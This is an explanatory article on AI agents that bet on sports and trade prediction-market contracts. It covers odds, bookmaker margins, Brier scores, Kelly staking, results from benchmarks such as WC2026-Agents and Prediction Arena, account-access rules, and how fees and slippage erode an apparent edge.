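# AI agents that place sports bets and trades on their own, and how people are meant to supervise them

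## Odds, markets and AI agents: the background

Between 12 January and 9 March 2026, six language models traded on Kalshi, an American exchange where people buy and sell contracts on future events. Each had an account with $10,000 of real money. Every 15 to 45 minutes, a program sent each model the latest prices and the state of its account. The model could search the web, look up its earlier notes and reply with an order, which the program checked and sent to the exchange. Nobody could override a trade under the experiment's rules (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *Prediction Arena*, 2026). The six models made 2,916 trades, and all six accounts ended below $10,000. The models could trade on the Super Bowl and NBA basketball, but most of the positions they held until the outcome was decided were on the weather.

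A betting agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that can place bets or trades through software tools without a person entering each one. Programs have forecast matches for decades, and a bad forecast by itself loses no money, but the errors of an agent with an account cost money at once, and the owner may be asleep when they happen. The owner therefore has to decide in advance what the agent may bet on, how much it may stake and what will stop it, and someone has to be responsible for the bets if things go wrong.

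Sports betting is the main case, but much of the evidence about agents comes from prediction markets such as Kalshi and from crypto trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) says that by mid-2026 language-model agents "routinely hold and move real money in public markets". One of the two systems it documents ran 3,505 agents for 21 days, each trading a user's cryptocurrency, and called the underlying model 7.5 million times, or about once per agent every 14 minutes.

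### Odds, implied probability and margin

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet returns per unit staked, including the stake. A $100 bet at odds of 1.90 returns $190 if it wins, a profit of $90, and nothing if it loses. The implied probability, one divided by the odds, is the chance of winning at which the bet would break even on average. For odds of 1.90, it is 52.6%.

If a bookmaker offers odds of 1.90 on each of two equal tennis players, the implied probability is 52.63% for each player, or 105.26% in total. The true probabilities add up to 100%, and the extra 5.26 points are the bookmaker's margin, which American bettors call the vig. If customers stake $100 on each player, the bookmaker takes in $200, pays out $190 whoever wins, and keeps $10.

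At these odds, a bettor therefore has to win 52.6% of bets to break even. Someone who picks players by tossing a coin wins half the bets and gets back $95 of every $100 staked. Someone who wins 51% of bets still loses about $3 of every $100.

Real margins can be this size. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) simulates a betting season for language models using real bookmakers' odds on the 2023–24 English Premier League, and puts the margin in those odds at around 5.3%. Football matches can also end in a draw, so there are three implied probabilities to add up instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same.

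Anyone who wants to estimate probabilities from odds has to remove the bookmaker's margin first. The simplest way is to divide each implied probability by their total, which brings 52.6% back to 50%. This method assumes that the bookmaker spreads the margin evenly over the outcomes, but long shots often carry more of it, so the method usually overestimates their chances.

### Bookmakers, exchanges and prediction markets

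A bookmaker sets the prices and takes the other side of every bet. A customer who wins steadily costs the firm money, and the firm can refuse the bet or limit its size. CBS News' *Betting companies cap winners, reward losers* reports on an investigation which found that companies like FanDuel, one of the two largest American sportsbooks, push hard to keep customers betting as their losses grow. The caps on winners are a problem for a betting agent, because a bookmaker could stop accepting its bets if it turned out to be good.

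On a betting exchange, customers bet against each other and the company that runs the exchange makes its money from commission, so it has much less reason to care who wins. Betfair is the best-known example. Its prices are good, as Gouker and Ramsey (2026) point out in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing*, but it has only a small share of online betting in Britain because most customers do not compare prices. A program that compares prices all day would behave differently from most customers.

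A prediction market works like an exchange but sells contracts instead of quoting odds. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price can be read as a probability. Bloomberg's *FanDuel Launches Latest Prediction Markets App, Chasing Rivals* (2025) calls this format more intuitive than the "moneyline" odds of American sportsbooks. A contract at 52.6 cents is the same bet as decimal odds of 1.90, or −111 on the moneyline.

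A contract has two prices at any moment, however, one for buying and one for selling. The market keeps them in an order book, a list of what people will pay for a contract and what they will sell one for. If the best offer to buy "Yes" is 48 cents and the best offer to sell it is 50, an agent that buys now pays 50 cents for something it could immediately resell for only 48. Zhang and colleagues write that gaps of 2 to 5 cents are common, so they valued their agents' holdings at what someone would pay for them. The gap has the same effect as a bookmaker's margin. An offer to buy Yes at 48 cents is also an offer to sell "No" at 52, so a trader who bought both sides immediately would pay $1.02 for a certain $1. Traders also pay fees, which Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, include among the things a trading agent's results critically depend on.

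A trader on Kalshi can also leave a position early by buying the opposite one, while a bookmaker's customer can get out of a bet only if the firm allows it. If an agent buys Yes at 50 cents and later buys No at 40, it has spent 90 cents on a pair that is worth $1 whatever happens. The exchange cancels the pair and releases the dollar, so the agent makes 10 cents before fees.

Most trading on these markets is on sport. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) puts sports betting at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. That share may since have fallen. Gouker's *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (2026) reports that at Robinhood, a stockbroking app that also offers event contracts, non-sports contracts made up about 30% of trading in the third quarter of 2026, up from 15% the quarter before. Kalshi's volume that quarter was about $142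 billion, and nearly half of it involved parlays, bets that pay only if several things all happen. Sports betting companies are also opening prediction markets. FanDuel opened one in five states in December 2025, and in the same month Bloomberg's *Matchbook to Launch UK Prediction Markets Ahead of US Entry* (2025) reported that Matchbook, a sports betting exchange, was about to open one in Britain.

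The word "trading" can cause confusion because bookmakers use it to mean setting the odds and deciding how much each customer may stake. Kambi, which supplies betting technology to sportsbooks, says that AI "traded" 48% of the bets on its network in 2025, up from 28% in 2024, and *Half Of Sports Bets ‘Traded’ By AI, Industry Tech Giant Says* explains that the company is using the word in this sense. Unlike that software, which acts for the bookmaker, a betting agent acts for the customer. If Kambi's figure is typical, the agent will often be betting at odds set by another AI system.

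### What turns a language model into an agent

A language model on its own only produces text, so it can predict who will win tonight's game but cannot place a bet. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes a program that calls the model in a loop. In Prediction Arena, each time through the loop, the program fetched prices, paid out finished markets, summarised the account, called the model, checked and executed any trades, and revalued the account.

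The model acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding program can run for it. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the program carries it out and returns the result as text. Grady and colleagues gave their agents four betting tools: one showed the day's matches and odds, one placed a bet, one reported the bankroll (the money set aside for betting), and one settled the bets and moved on to the next matchday. Developers can use existing packages instead of writing such tools themselves. For example, oddsrail connects an AI agent to prediction markets and starts in dry-run mode, which is for testing before the agent places real orders.

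A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program also has to supply a memory, usually notes that the model wrote earlier and can search. Placing orders requires credentials, the passwords or keys that make an order count as the account holder's, but the model itself doesn't need to have them. In Prediction Arena, the agents could not contact the exchange directly. The program around them sent the orders and rejected any request for a tool that was not on its list.

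*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of one turn of such a loop. At 7 a.m. UTC on 20 March 2026, their Raven-Agent fetched 1,544 markets from Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, kept 92 after filtering and picked 12 to examine more closely. One was on whether crude oil would reach $100 by the end of the month, and its price implied a 65.4% chance. The agent started from that figure and subtracted 20 percentage points because the contract depended on an official settlement price rather than the day's high, 17 because the event page mentioned only oil above $70, 10 because so little time remained, and 0.4 for the readers' comments, most of which were jokes. That left 18%, and the agent proposed buying No at 34.6 cents. The subtractions look more exact than they are, since the record gives no reason why the settlement rule should be worth 20 points rather than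 8. The same agent also sent real orders to Polymarket, and its trade history includes NBA basketball and Formula 1.

In Hong Kong, from the 1980s, long before today's AI agents, the gamblers Bill Benter and Alan Woods built a large business betting on horse races by computer. Benter's system, as Grady and colleagues summarise it, used a logit model, a statistical formula, to estimate each horse's probability of winning from facts about it. It then blended that estimate with the probability implied by the public's betting, which corrected some of the formula's bias and showed where the public had priced a horse wrongly. A separate calculation set the stake at a cautious fraction of the amount given by the Kelly criterion, the rule for making a bankroll grow fastest in the long run. It also allowed for the way a large bet worsens its own odds.

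People had chosen every part of Benter's system, including which facts went in, how to weigh them and how much to stake. It would produce the same bet given the same race, and it could do only what its programmers had written down. A language-model agent gets its instructions in ordinary sentences and works out the steps itself. It can follow up an injury report that no programmer anticipated, but it can also misread a contract. The procedure that Zhang and colleagues proposed to their agents had a separate step for checking which side of a market wins under which conditions. A program like Benter's would hardly need that step at every bet. An extreme example of such an agent is *Phil the self-improving trader*, a hobby project in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code bets on short-term Polymarket questions, including daily sports, and rewrites its own strategy after every resolved bet.

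Some systems mix the two approaches, though. Raven-Agent takes its probabilities from a language model, but ordinary fixed code ranks the bets, sizes them and can reject them. The agents in KellyBench had to write their own statistical models before betting, so they used Benter's method but did the programming themselves.

### Products that suggest, prepare or place bets

Most commercial products are far from autonomous, and many only suggest bets. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, a summary of reporting by *Wired* with market figures up to 2025, describes MonsterGPT, a chatbot that gathers sports data, predicts winners and costs $77 a month. It also describes Rithmm, which lets subscribers build their own prediction models without writing code. The customer still has to place the bet at a sportsbook.

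FanDuel's AceAI also prepares the bet. A customer types a request, say for Argentina to win and Lionel Messi to score, and the software fills in a betslip for the customer to confirm. FanDuel (2026) told the gambling regulator in Massachusetts that it had designed the product not to give recommendations or advice. Hello Rookie's *FanDuel’s AceAI Betting Assistant Hits 158,000 Queries With Soccer Coverage Added* reported that FanDuel had extended AceAI to football ahead of the World Cup in June 2026. The 158,000 queries are a modest number for a company that had some 202,000 users in Massachusetts alone in March. In September, *FanDuel Adds Rewards Club, AI Tools Ahead of NFL Season* (2026) reported that FanDuel had added more AI research tools across the app.

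Products that place the bet themselves are rarer, and those built for sport tend not to last. Sire, a startup, runs agents that bet from a crypto wallet during matches, for example that a tennis player who has just served an ace will serve another, and sells customers shares in the pooled result. The blockchain company Zilliqa built a horse-racing agent called Ava but gave it up because the agent, the wallet and the betting sites could not synchronize quickly enough. Another product, WagerGPT, failed after promising too much. Given this turnover, a description from 2025 is weak evidence that Sire or the subscription chatbots are still in business in late 2026. The sports media company Boardroom has noted that sportsbooks' terms of service forbid customers to let a machine place the bet, which probably helps explain why FanDuel's own assistant stops at the betslip.

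The newer products of this kind have appeared in prediction markets. On 23 September 2026, the investing app Public announced agents that trade Kalshi contracts under rules the customer has approved (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*).

The same model can be used in any of these arrangements. In April 2026, Shin (2026) described in *Claude Picks My Kalshi Bets* asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to research Kalshi and choose trades. Shin then confirmed the trades by hand, with no limit on their size. Two other Claude agents of Shin's, Atlas and Mirror, were already trading on Kalshi without confirmation, but they could risk no more than $5 at a time.

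## How a forecast differs from a bet

The day before Brazil met Norway at the 2026 World Cup, an AI model gave Brazil a 55% chance of winning, Norway 20%, and a draw 25%. It also put a virtual $40 on Brazil. Norway won 2–1. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) report the case in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, which describes an experiment called WC2026-Agents. The three percentages were a forecast, which states probabilities and commits no money, while the $40 was a bet, a stake on one outcome at a given price.

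Only the result of the match counts for or against the forecast. The bettor's profit or loss also depends on the odds and the stake. If Brazil had won, a $40 bet would have made a profit of $20 at odds of 1.50 and $40 at odds of 2.00. Until the match ends, the bettor cannot use that $40 for anything else. A forecaster who hears at noon that Brazil's goalkeeper is injured can publish a new forecast, but a bettor usually cannot take the bet back.

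### The Brier score

The most common measure of a forecast is the Brier score. Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the stated probabilities. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The Brazil forecast scored 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.80², or about 1.0. It would have scored about 0.3 if Brazil had won. A forecast that gives each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance scores 0.67 whatever happens.

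For yes-or-no questions, many researchers square only the error in the probability given to "Yes". The worst score is then 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. But it doesn't show how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, so forecasters can only be ranked against each other. The score also doesn't reflect the price of a bet.

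### Why accurate forecasters can lose money

Suppose a bettor backs favourites at odds of 1.40 and wins 70% of the time. For every $100 staked, the bettor gets back an average of $98. Another bettor who wins only 30% of the time, but at odds of 4.00, gets back $120 for the same stake.

An agent that gives good probabilities instead of picking winners can still lose money. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of a contract priced at 50 cents on an event whose true chance is 60%. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The first is much closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, about 0.26 against 0.33. But because 45% is below the price, the first forecaster buys No and loses 10 cents per contract on average. The second buys Yes and makes 10 cents per contract on average.

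Neither forecast was as close to the true chance as the price, which was only 10 points off. If a forecast on a yes-or-no question is closer to the true chance than the price is, it always falls on the profitable side of the price, at least before costs. A bettor therefore has to be more accurate than the price, not just more accurate than other people. But nobody can observe the true chance of a single match, so the accuracy of forecasts and prices can only be compared on average over many events.

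A bet's profit also depends on when it is placed. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a 2026 study of human traders by Joshua Della Vedova, in which the more accurate traders made no more money than the others. The accurate traders were usually right because they traded after the news had come out, and by then the price had moved.

Training a model to predict better can reduce its profits. In *The Losing Winner* (2025), researchers trained a small language model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. Its predictions improved, but in simulated trading it earned less than the untrained version. The training rewarded correct labels regardless of how far the price moved, so a correct prediction on a quiet day counted as much as one on a day when more money was at stake. For reasons like these, the survey *LLM-based Agents for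 Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that studies report forecast quality separately from returns.

### The stake and the Kelly criterion

A bettor with a real advantage still has to decide how much to stake. The Kelly criterion gives the share of the bankroll to put on a bet:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per unit staked, which is the decimal odds minus one. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + rf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the bankroll grows at an average logarithmic rate of p ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f) per bet. The formula gives the f that maximizes this rate. It uses logarithms because wins and losses compound. For example, a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the money.

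At decimal odds of 2.0, r is 1. A bettor who believes the chance is 55% should stake 0.55 − 0.45, or 10% of the bankroll. If the belief is right, the expected log growth is about 0.005 per bet, and 200 bets at that rate multiply the bankroll by about 2.7. If the true chance is 50%, the same stakes leave about 37% of the starting bankroll after 200 bets. The table gives the multiples for other stakes.

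| Share of bankroll staked | After 200 bets, if the true chance is 55% | After 200 bets, if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (quarter Kelly) | 1.55 | 0.94 |
| 5% (half Kelly) | 2.12 | 0.78 |
| 10% (full Kelly) | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 20% (double Kelly) | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Staking 20% produces no growth, even though every bet is a good one. Many such bettors would average a 52-fold gain, but a few lucky ones would hold nearly all of it. The formula gives a stake of 20% when the bettor believes the chance of winning is 60%. A bettor who is right that the price is too low, but overestimates the chance by five points, therefore gets no growth.

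A bookmaker's margin leaves even less room for error. At odds of 1.90, the Kelly stake for an estimated 55% chance is only 5% of the bankroll, and the bet has no edge if that estimate is two and a half points too high.

The table also shows why practitioners stake a fraction of the Kelly amount. Staking half the Kelly amount keeps about three quarters of the growth rate, and if there turns out to be no edge, it costs 22% of the bankroll instead of 63%. Wang and colleagues had their Raven-Agent stake a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probabilities were estimates.

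Full Kelly staking did badly with real forecasts from language models. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) simulated several ways of betting on 94,453 forecasts that 18 models had made about Kalshi and Polymarket events. The figures imply that full Kelly lost essentially the whole budget for four of the five leading forecasters they compared. It multiplied the budget more than thirteenfold for the fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, but with a very large margin of error.

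Grady and colleagues show that, when the odds contain no margin, a full Kelly bettor's growth rate is the distance of the market's probabilities from the true ones minus the distance of the bettor's own. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which goes with the logarithmic score rather than the Brier score, and the two scores can disagree about which forecast is better. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the true chances of three outcomes are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market has them at 80%, 10% and 10%, and the forecaster at 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster has the better Brier score, but Kelly staking loses 28% of the bankroll on average. The example is extreme because both sets of probabilities are very inaccurate, but it shows that whether a forecaster is "more accurate than the market" can depend on the score used.

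Wang and colleagues replayed one set of Raven-Agent's recorded forecasts under five staking rules to isolate the effect of staking. Staking $10 on each of the 58 forecasts with an apparent edge lost 10.7% of the money staked. Spreading the same $580 in proportion to the size of the apparent edge lost 55.5%, because the agent was most wrong where it saw the largest edges. Raven-Agent's own rule, which rejected 16 of the bets and used quarter Kelly stakes on the rest, made 15.9%. That profit was only $131 over 42 bets, which is weak evidence that the rule works. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time.

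The time until a bet settles also matters, because the stake is locked up until then. Raven-Agent ranked its candidates by expected profit per dollar per month. On that measure, a 4% edge on a game two days away scores twelve times as high as a 30% edge on a question that takes six months to resolve.

### Four models at the World Cup

WC2026-Agents gives the clearest comparison of forecasts and bets in sport. About 24 hours before each of the tournament's 104 matches, Ding and colleagues asked four AI systems to search the web, give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and bet up to $100 of virtual money. Bets paid out at real odds, based on the result after 90 minutes.

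| | Brier score | Bets placed | Total staked | Bets won | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 73 | $1,519 | 33% | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.473 | 55 | $1,471 | 51% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 103 | $8,660 | 63% | +3.7% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.471 | 104 | $6,305 | 67% | +10.3% |
| Betting odds, margin removed | 0.469 | – | – | – | – |

The models had the same favourite in 92% of matches, so agents like these would also crowd into the same bets. None had a better Brier score than the odds, but the gap between the odds and the best model was tiny, and different results in a match or two could have reversed it. The models' probabilities correlated so closely with the odds (0.97 to 0.99) that the models had little chance of scoring much better or worse.

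The models' bets were much less alike than their forecasts. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time, and lost 24% on those bets. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident. Grok nearly always backed the favourite and staked more when it was more confident. Gemini staked $84 on average, close to the maximum, whatever the match. Ding and colleagues write that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four models, but in their own results Grok made a 33% profit on its five such bets, which are too few to support a conclusion either way.

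Luck could easily account for most of the spread in returns, which ran from −18% to +10%. The experiment's hit rates and returns allow a rough calculation, treating each model's stakes as equal and its results as independent. Chance alone would typically move the return by about 14 percentage points in either direction for Claude and ChatGPT, and by about 8 for Gemini and Grok, which placed more bets and at shorter odds. With these margins, the best and worst of four equally skilled bettors would finish roughly 20 points apart on average, compared with the actual spread of 28. Unequal stakes make the effect of luck larger.

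Favourites did unusually well at this World Cup. Teams that the odds gave about a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time. Betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have made $1,041 without any forecasting, a return of 10%, which is about the same as Grok's 10.3%. In a tournament with more upsets, Claude might have finished first. The differences in how the models chose and sized their bets persisted over dozens of matches, so they look more stable than the ranking.

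*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark of agents that trade shares, found that even a single year-long run was not enough to tell most models apart. At about even odds, it takes around 1,600 bets to distinguish a 5% edge from no edge at the usual confidence level.

### What the forecasting contests measure

AI forecasts have become very good. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time, so the round was a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still have some advantage, since four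 of the ten finished above every bot. The result also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems took the top two places in the final ranking, AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

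ForecastBench, another comparison, gives a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record at predicting events. Good Judgment, a company that employs them, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people who had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. The objection to the word "parity" is fair, but the Metaculus results show much the same thing and do not depend on those old forecasts.

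A bettor needs to know how the AI compares with the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) makes this comparison for the market questions on ForecastBench, where forecasters see the current price before they answer. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 did worse than they would have by repeating the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. In Gu and colleagues' more favourable data, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all had slightly better Brier scores than the market, by 0.003 to 0.008, with margins of error that excluded zero. Because the comparison included 18 models, one of these results could be due to chance, though probably not all three. The best models may therefore have a small advantage over prices on some markets, but this is much less certain than their advantage over most people.

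### Does good forecasting make betting safe?

An AI agent that forecasts well can still bet badly, because it bets where its estimate differs most from the price, and those are often the events where it has made a mistake. This can happen even if its estimates are more accurate than the price on average. Imagine a hundred evenly matched games, all correctly priced at 50%, and a model whose estimates are usually within a few points of that. If it bets only when its estimate is 55% or more, every bet it places is an error. This weakens the argument that it should be safe to let an AI bet because it predicts as well as the best humans in forecasting contests.

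This affects some models more than others. Gu and colleagues measured how often each model picked the correct side as its disagreement with the price grew. The rate fell steeply for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 but hardly at all for Gemini 3 and Claude Opus, which mostly stayed close to the price. An overall Brier score can hide this difference because most of the forecasts it averages are ones nobody would bet on.

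The argument also depends on the agent betting sensible amounts, which a forecasting contest doesn't test. In KellyBench, where models had to size their own bets, every model lost money on average.

Even perfect forecasts and Kelly stakes would not make betting safe. The earlier bettor, who stakes 10% at odds of 2.0 and is exactly right that the chance of winning is 55%, needs 106 wins in 200 bets to finish ahead and expects 110. The chance of finishing behind is about 26%, or about 11% with quarter Kelly stakes. An owner looking at such an account could not tell whether the agent was unlucky or bad at betting.

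A defender of autonomous betting can reply that these are all failures of forecasting in a broader sense. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it puts at 55% happen 55% of the time. If it stays calibrated even when it disagrees with the market price, so that events it puts at 55% and the market at 50% still happen 55% of the time, then its apparent edges are real and it is no longer betting on its own mistakes. It could set its stakes with the Kelly formula, and it would decline most bets because it would usually agree with the price. It could presumably also learn to allow for fees and its own uncertainty.

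The best support for this reply is a proof by Gu and colleagues. For any proper scoring rule, they show that a matching betting strategy makes an expected profit whenever the forecast scores better than the price, as long as the bets don't move the price too much. For the Brier score, the strategy is to buy contracts in proportion to the difference between the forecast and the price. The expected profit is the improvement in score over the price, plus a bonus that grows with the distance between forecast and price, minus the cost of moving the market. Because of this bonus, the forecaster who said 90% could make money despite a poor score.

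The researchers also tried the method with real money. Over 26 days in April and May 2026, an agent using Gemini 3 turned $200 on Kalshi into $360.67 after paying $26.31 in fees. It issued 1,605 forecasts but completed only 236 orders, so it declined most opportunities. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. That is still good, but the period was short and the account was small. One of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm.

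I think the reply is right in principle, but it asks for much more than the contests have shown.

The agent's forecasts must be calibrated on the events where it disagrees with the market, and good calibration on average does not establish that. A forecaster who gives every home team a 45% chance is perfectly calibrated if home teams win 45% of their games, but would lose steadily by betting against odds that distinguish strong teams from weak ones. The proof covers expected profit but not the risk of large losses along the way. In the Kalshi trial, the model also did not learn to size its stakes or avoid unsuitable markets. The researchers used a formula to set the stakes and filtered out contracts with ambiguous rules and types of question that language models are known to forecast badly.

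An owner could still test whether a particular agent is calibrated well enough by recording its forecasts next to the prices and checking the cases where they differ. Showing a 5% edge from the betting results alone would take about six months at the trial's pace of nine orders a day, and the owner would have to start again if the model were replaced with a new version during that time.

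## The steps from a forecast to a settled bet

An agent whose forecasts are more accurate than the market price still has to turn them into bets. It needs an account, a contract that matches its forecast, a price that has not moved, someone to take the other side, and an accurate record of what it bought. These steps can be called the "last mile", a telecommunications term for the final connection to the customer's premises, though the phrase is not an established term in betting.

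An agent can fix some errors at no cost by canceling an order before anyone accepts it. Once a trade is complete, the agent can only offset it with another one, usually at a loss.

### Getting access to an account

Access has been the main obstacle at ordinary bookmakers. Under Caesars Sportsbook's *House Rules*, the company may not accept bets from people using "unauthorized automated bet placement technology" or from people betting on behalf of others. The word "unauthorized" leaves Caesars free to approve an agent. ConductAtlas' *DraftKings Terms of Use* (2026) reproduces terms in which DraftKings bans scripts and other automated means, but these cover its fantasy contests, and its sportsbook may have different terms.

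FanDuel's rules are less explicit. Its Massachusetts house rules of July 2026 bar anyone "placing sports wagers as agents or proxies for others" from betting or collecting winnings (FanDuel, 2026). The rule does not mention AI, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers software that bets its owner's money from its owner's account. Even FanDuel's own assistant, AceAI, leaves the customer to confirm the bet. A customer who lets another company's agent place a bet risks not being paid if it wins.

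Even with permission, an agent could not open the account. FanDuel's customers in Massachusetts must be at least 21, be inside the state when they bet, and not have excluded themselves from gambling. An agent cannot meet the age requirement, and the rented server it runs on may be in another state, so a person has to pass the checks and then give the agent the login. Deposits come from that person's debit card, bank or PayPal account, each of which has its own security checks. FanDuel can still refuse a bet or reduce the stake, for one customer or for everyone.

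A crypto wallet avoids several of these problems, which probably explains why Sire and other early projects used one. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls its money, and a program can hold the key. Sire's agents could pay for bets during a tennis match without a bank or a person approving each payment. Because customers bought shares in the pooled result, only Sire needed access to a betting site.

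A crypto wallet solves only the payment problem, and Zilliqa's horse-racing agent Ava failed despite having one. Crypto transfers are also irreversible, so money an agent sends to the wrong address is normally lost.

Prediction markets are much more open to software. Kalshi knowingly accepts orders from programs, and its *API Documentation* describes an official programming interface through which they can fetch prices and send orders directly. It also describes ready-made code in two programming languages and a demo exchange for practice. A person still has to open the account and create the key that the program uses to sign its requests.

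The main change in 2026 was that connecting a language model to such an interface took little work. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for offering tools to language models. A developer writes a "server" that turns, say, a Kalshi order into a tool, and any assistant that supports the protocol can then use it. Claude Marketplaces' *Kalshi MCP Server* lists a 26-tool server that a user can add to Claude Code with a single command. The server works in demo mode by default, and it prepares and sends orders in separate steps. oddsrail uses the same protocol and offers one-click installation.

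Much of this software comes from outsiders and has had little use. The 26-tool server had one star on the code-sharing site GitHub, which suggests that hardly anyone had tried it. CopyleftDev's *Kalshi Kernel*, another unofficial server, is a pre-release that its publisher describes as not ready for trading. The protocol also doesn't give anyone permission to bet, so a server for a bookmaker that bans automated betting would only make the ban easier to break.

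Owners can undo some access mistakes. If a Kalshi key leaks, the owner can permanently disable it by deleting it, but any trades already made with it stand.

### Reading the contract

Next, the agent has to find a market that matches its forecast. Bets that look the same can have very different chances of winning. In football, FanDuel settles ordinary bets on regular time plus stoppage time, and ignores extra time and penalties. Suppose a team has a 45% chance of winning a cup final in regular time, a 27% chance of drawing, and an even chance of winning if the final goes further. Its chance of winning the cup is then 58.5%. An agent that compares this figure with odds implying a 46% chance of winning in regular time will wrongly calculate an edge of more than 12 percentage points.

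Some rules change the payout instead of the outcome. FanDuel gives the example of a $20 bet at odds of +200 (3.0 in decimal odds) that a golfer will finish in the top ten. If the golfer ties for ninth with two others, three players share two places, and FanDuel counts only two thirds of the stake. The bet still counts as a win but returns $40 instead of $60. An agent that leaves ties out of its calculation will overestimate its edge on every bet of this kind.

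Each Kalshi contract has its own terms, which name the source that decides the outcome, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. An agent has to read the terms of every contract, since next week's contract on the same team may have different ones.

A bettor who misreads a market is not entitled to a refund. FanDuel makes customers responsible for checking that they picked the selection they intended, even when two competitors share a name. On an exchange, an agent that notices the mistake before the event can trade out of the position. FanDuel offers a similar option, Cash Out, on some bets, but a request can fail if the odds move or the market closes during processing.

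The bookmaker has more protection against its own mistakes. If FanDuel posts odds that are clearly wrong, it can ask the Massachusetts regulator for permission to cancel the bet or pay it at the correct price. This matters especially for an agent that searches thousands of markets for the largest edge, because it will rank misprinted odds first and, if it uses a Kelly-style formula, place a large stake on them.

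### Choosing the side and the stake

After finding a good price, the agent has to specify which side it wants in the exchange's format. In Kalshi's *Create Order (V2)*, "bid" and "ask" refer only to the Yes contract. To buy No at 47 cents, the agent therefore sends an "ask" at 53 cents, which means selling Yes. If it sends a "bid" at 53 cents by mistake, it offers to buy Yes. The exchange cannot detect the error because both orders are valid.

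Conventions also differ between companies and change over time. The stockbroker Interactive Brokers does not let customers sell contracts from the ForecastEx exchange. They have to buy the opposite contract instead, and the broker cancels the pair. Kalshi's older order format described direction differently, and the company planned to start retiring it no earlier than 6 May 2026. A language model that learned the old format in training may still use it, so the developer should give the model a tool that does the translation in ordinary code.

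The agent also has to convert the stake from dollars to contracts, because the Kelly formula gives an amount of money and Kalshi takes orders in contracts. At 53 cents per contract, a $53 stake buys 100 contracts before fees. An agent that orders 53 contracts by mistake stakes only about $28. That error is harmless, and the agent can correct it with a second order if the price is still available.

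### How two cents can turn a profit into a loss

Suppose an agent puts the chance of an event at 56% and finds a Yes contract on offer at 53 cents. The contract is worth 56 cents on average if the estimate is right, so the agent appears to have an edge of 3 cents. It also has to pay a fee. Kalshi gave its general formula in a 2022 filing with its federal regulator:

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P)

Here C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. The fee for one contract at 53 cents is 0.07 × 0.53 × 0.47, or about 1.7 cents. That leaves an expected profit of 1.3 cents.

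While the agent spends a minute searching the news and writing its reasoning, someone else buys the contracts at 53 cents. The next offer is at 55 cents. The fee is still about 1.7 cents, so the expected loss is now 0.7 cents per contract, even though the forecast has not changed and may be exactly right. Slippage is the gap between the price at the time of the decision and the price the agent gets, which here is 2 cents.

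| Price paid | Fee | Expected profit if the true chance is 56% | Expected profit if the true chance is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 cents | 1.74 cents | +1.26 cents | +0.26 cents |
| 54 cents | 1.74 cents | +0.26 cents | −0.74 cents |
| 55 cents | 1.73 cents | −0.73 cents | −1.73 cents |

One cent of slippage costs as much as one percentage point of error in the forecast. The agent breaks even at about 54.3 cents, so in a market that trades in whole cents it should pay no more than 54.

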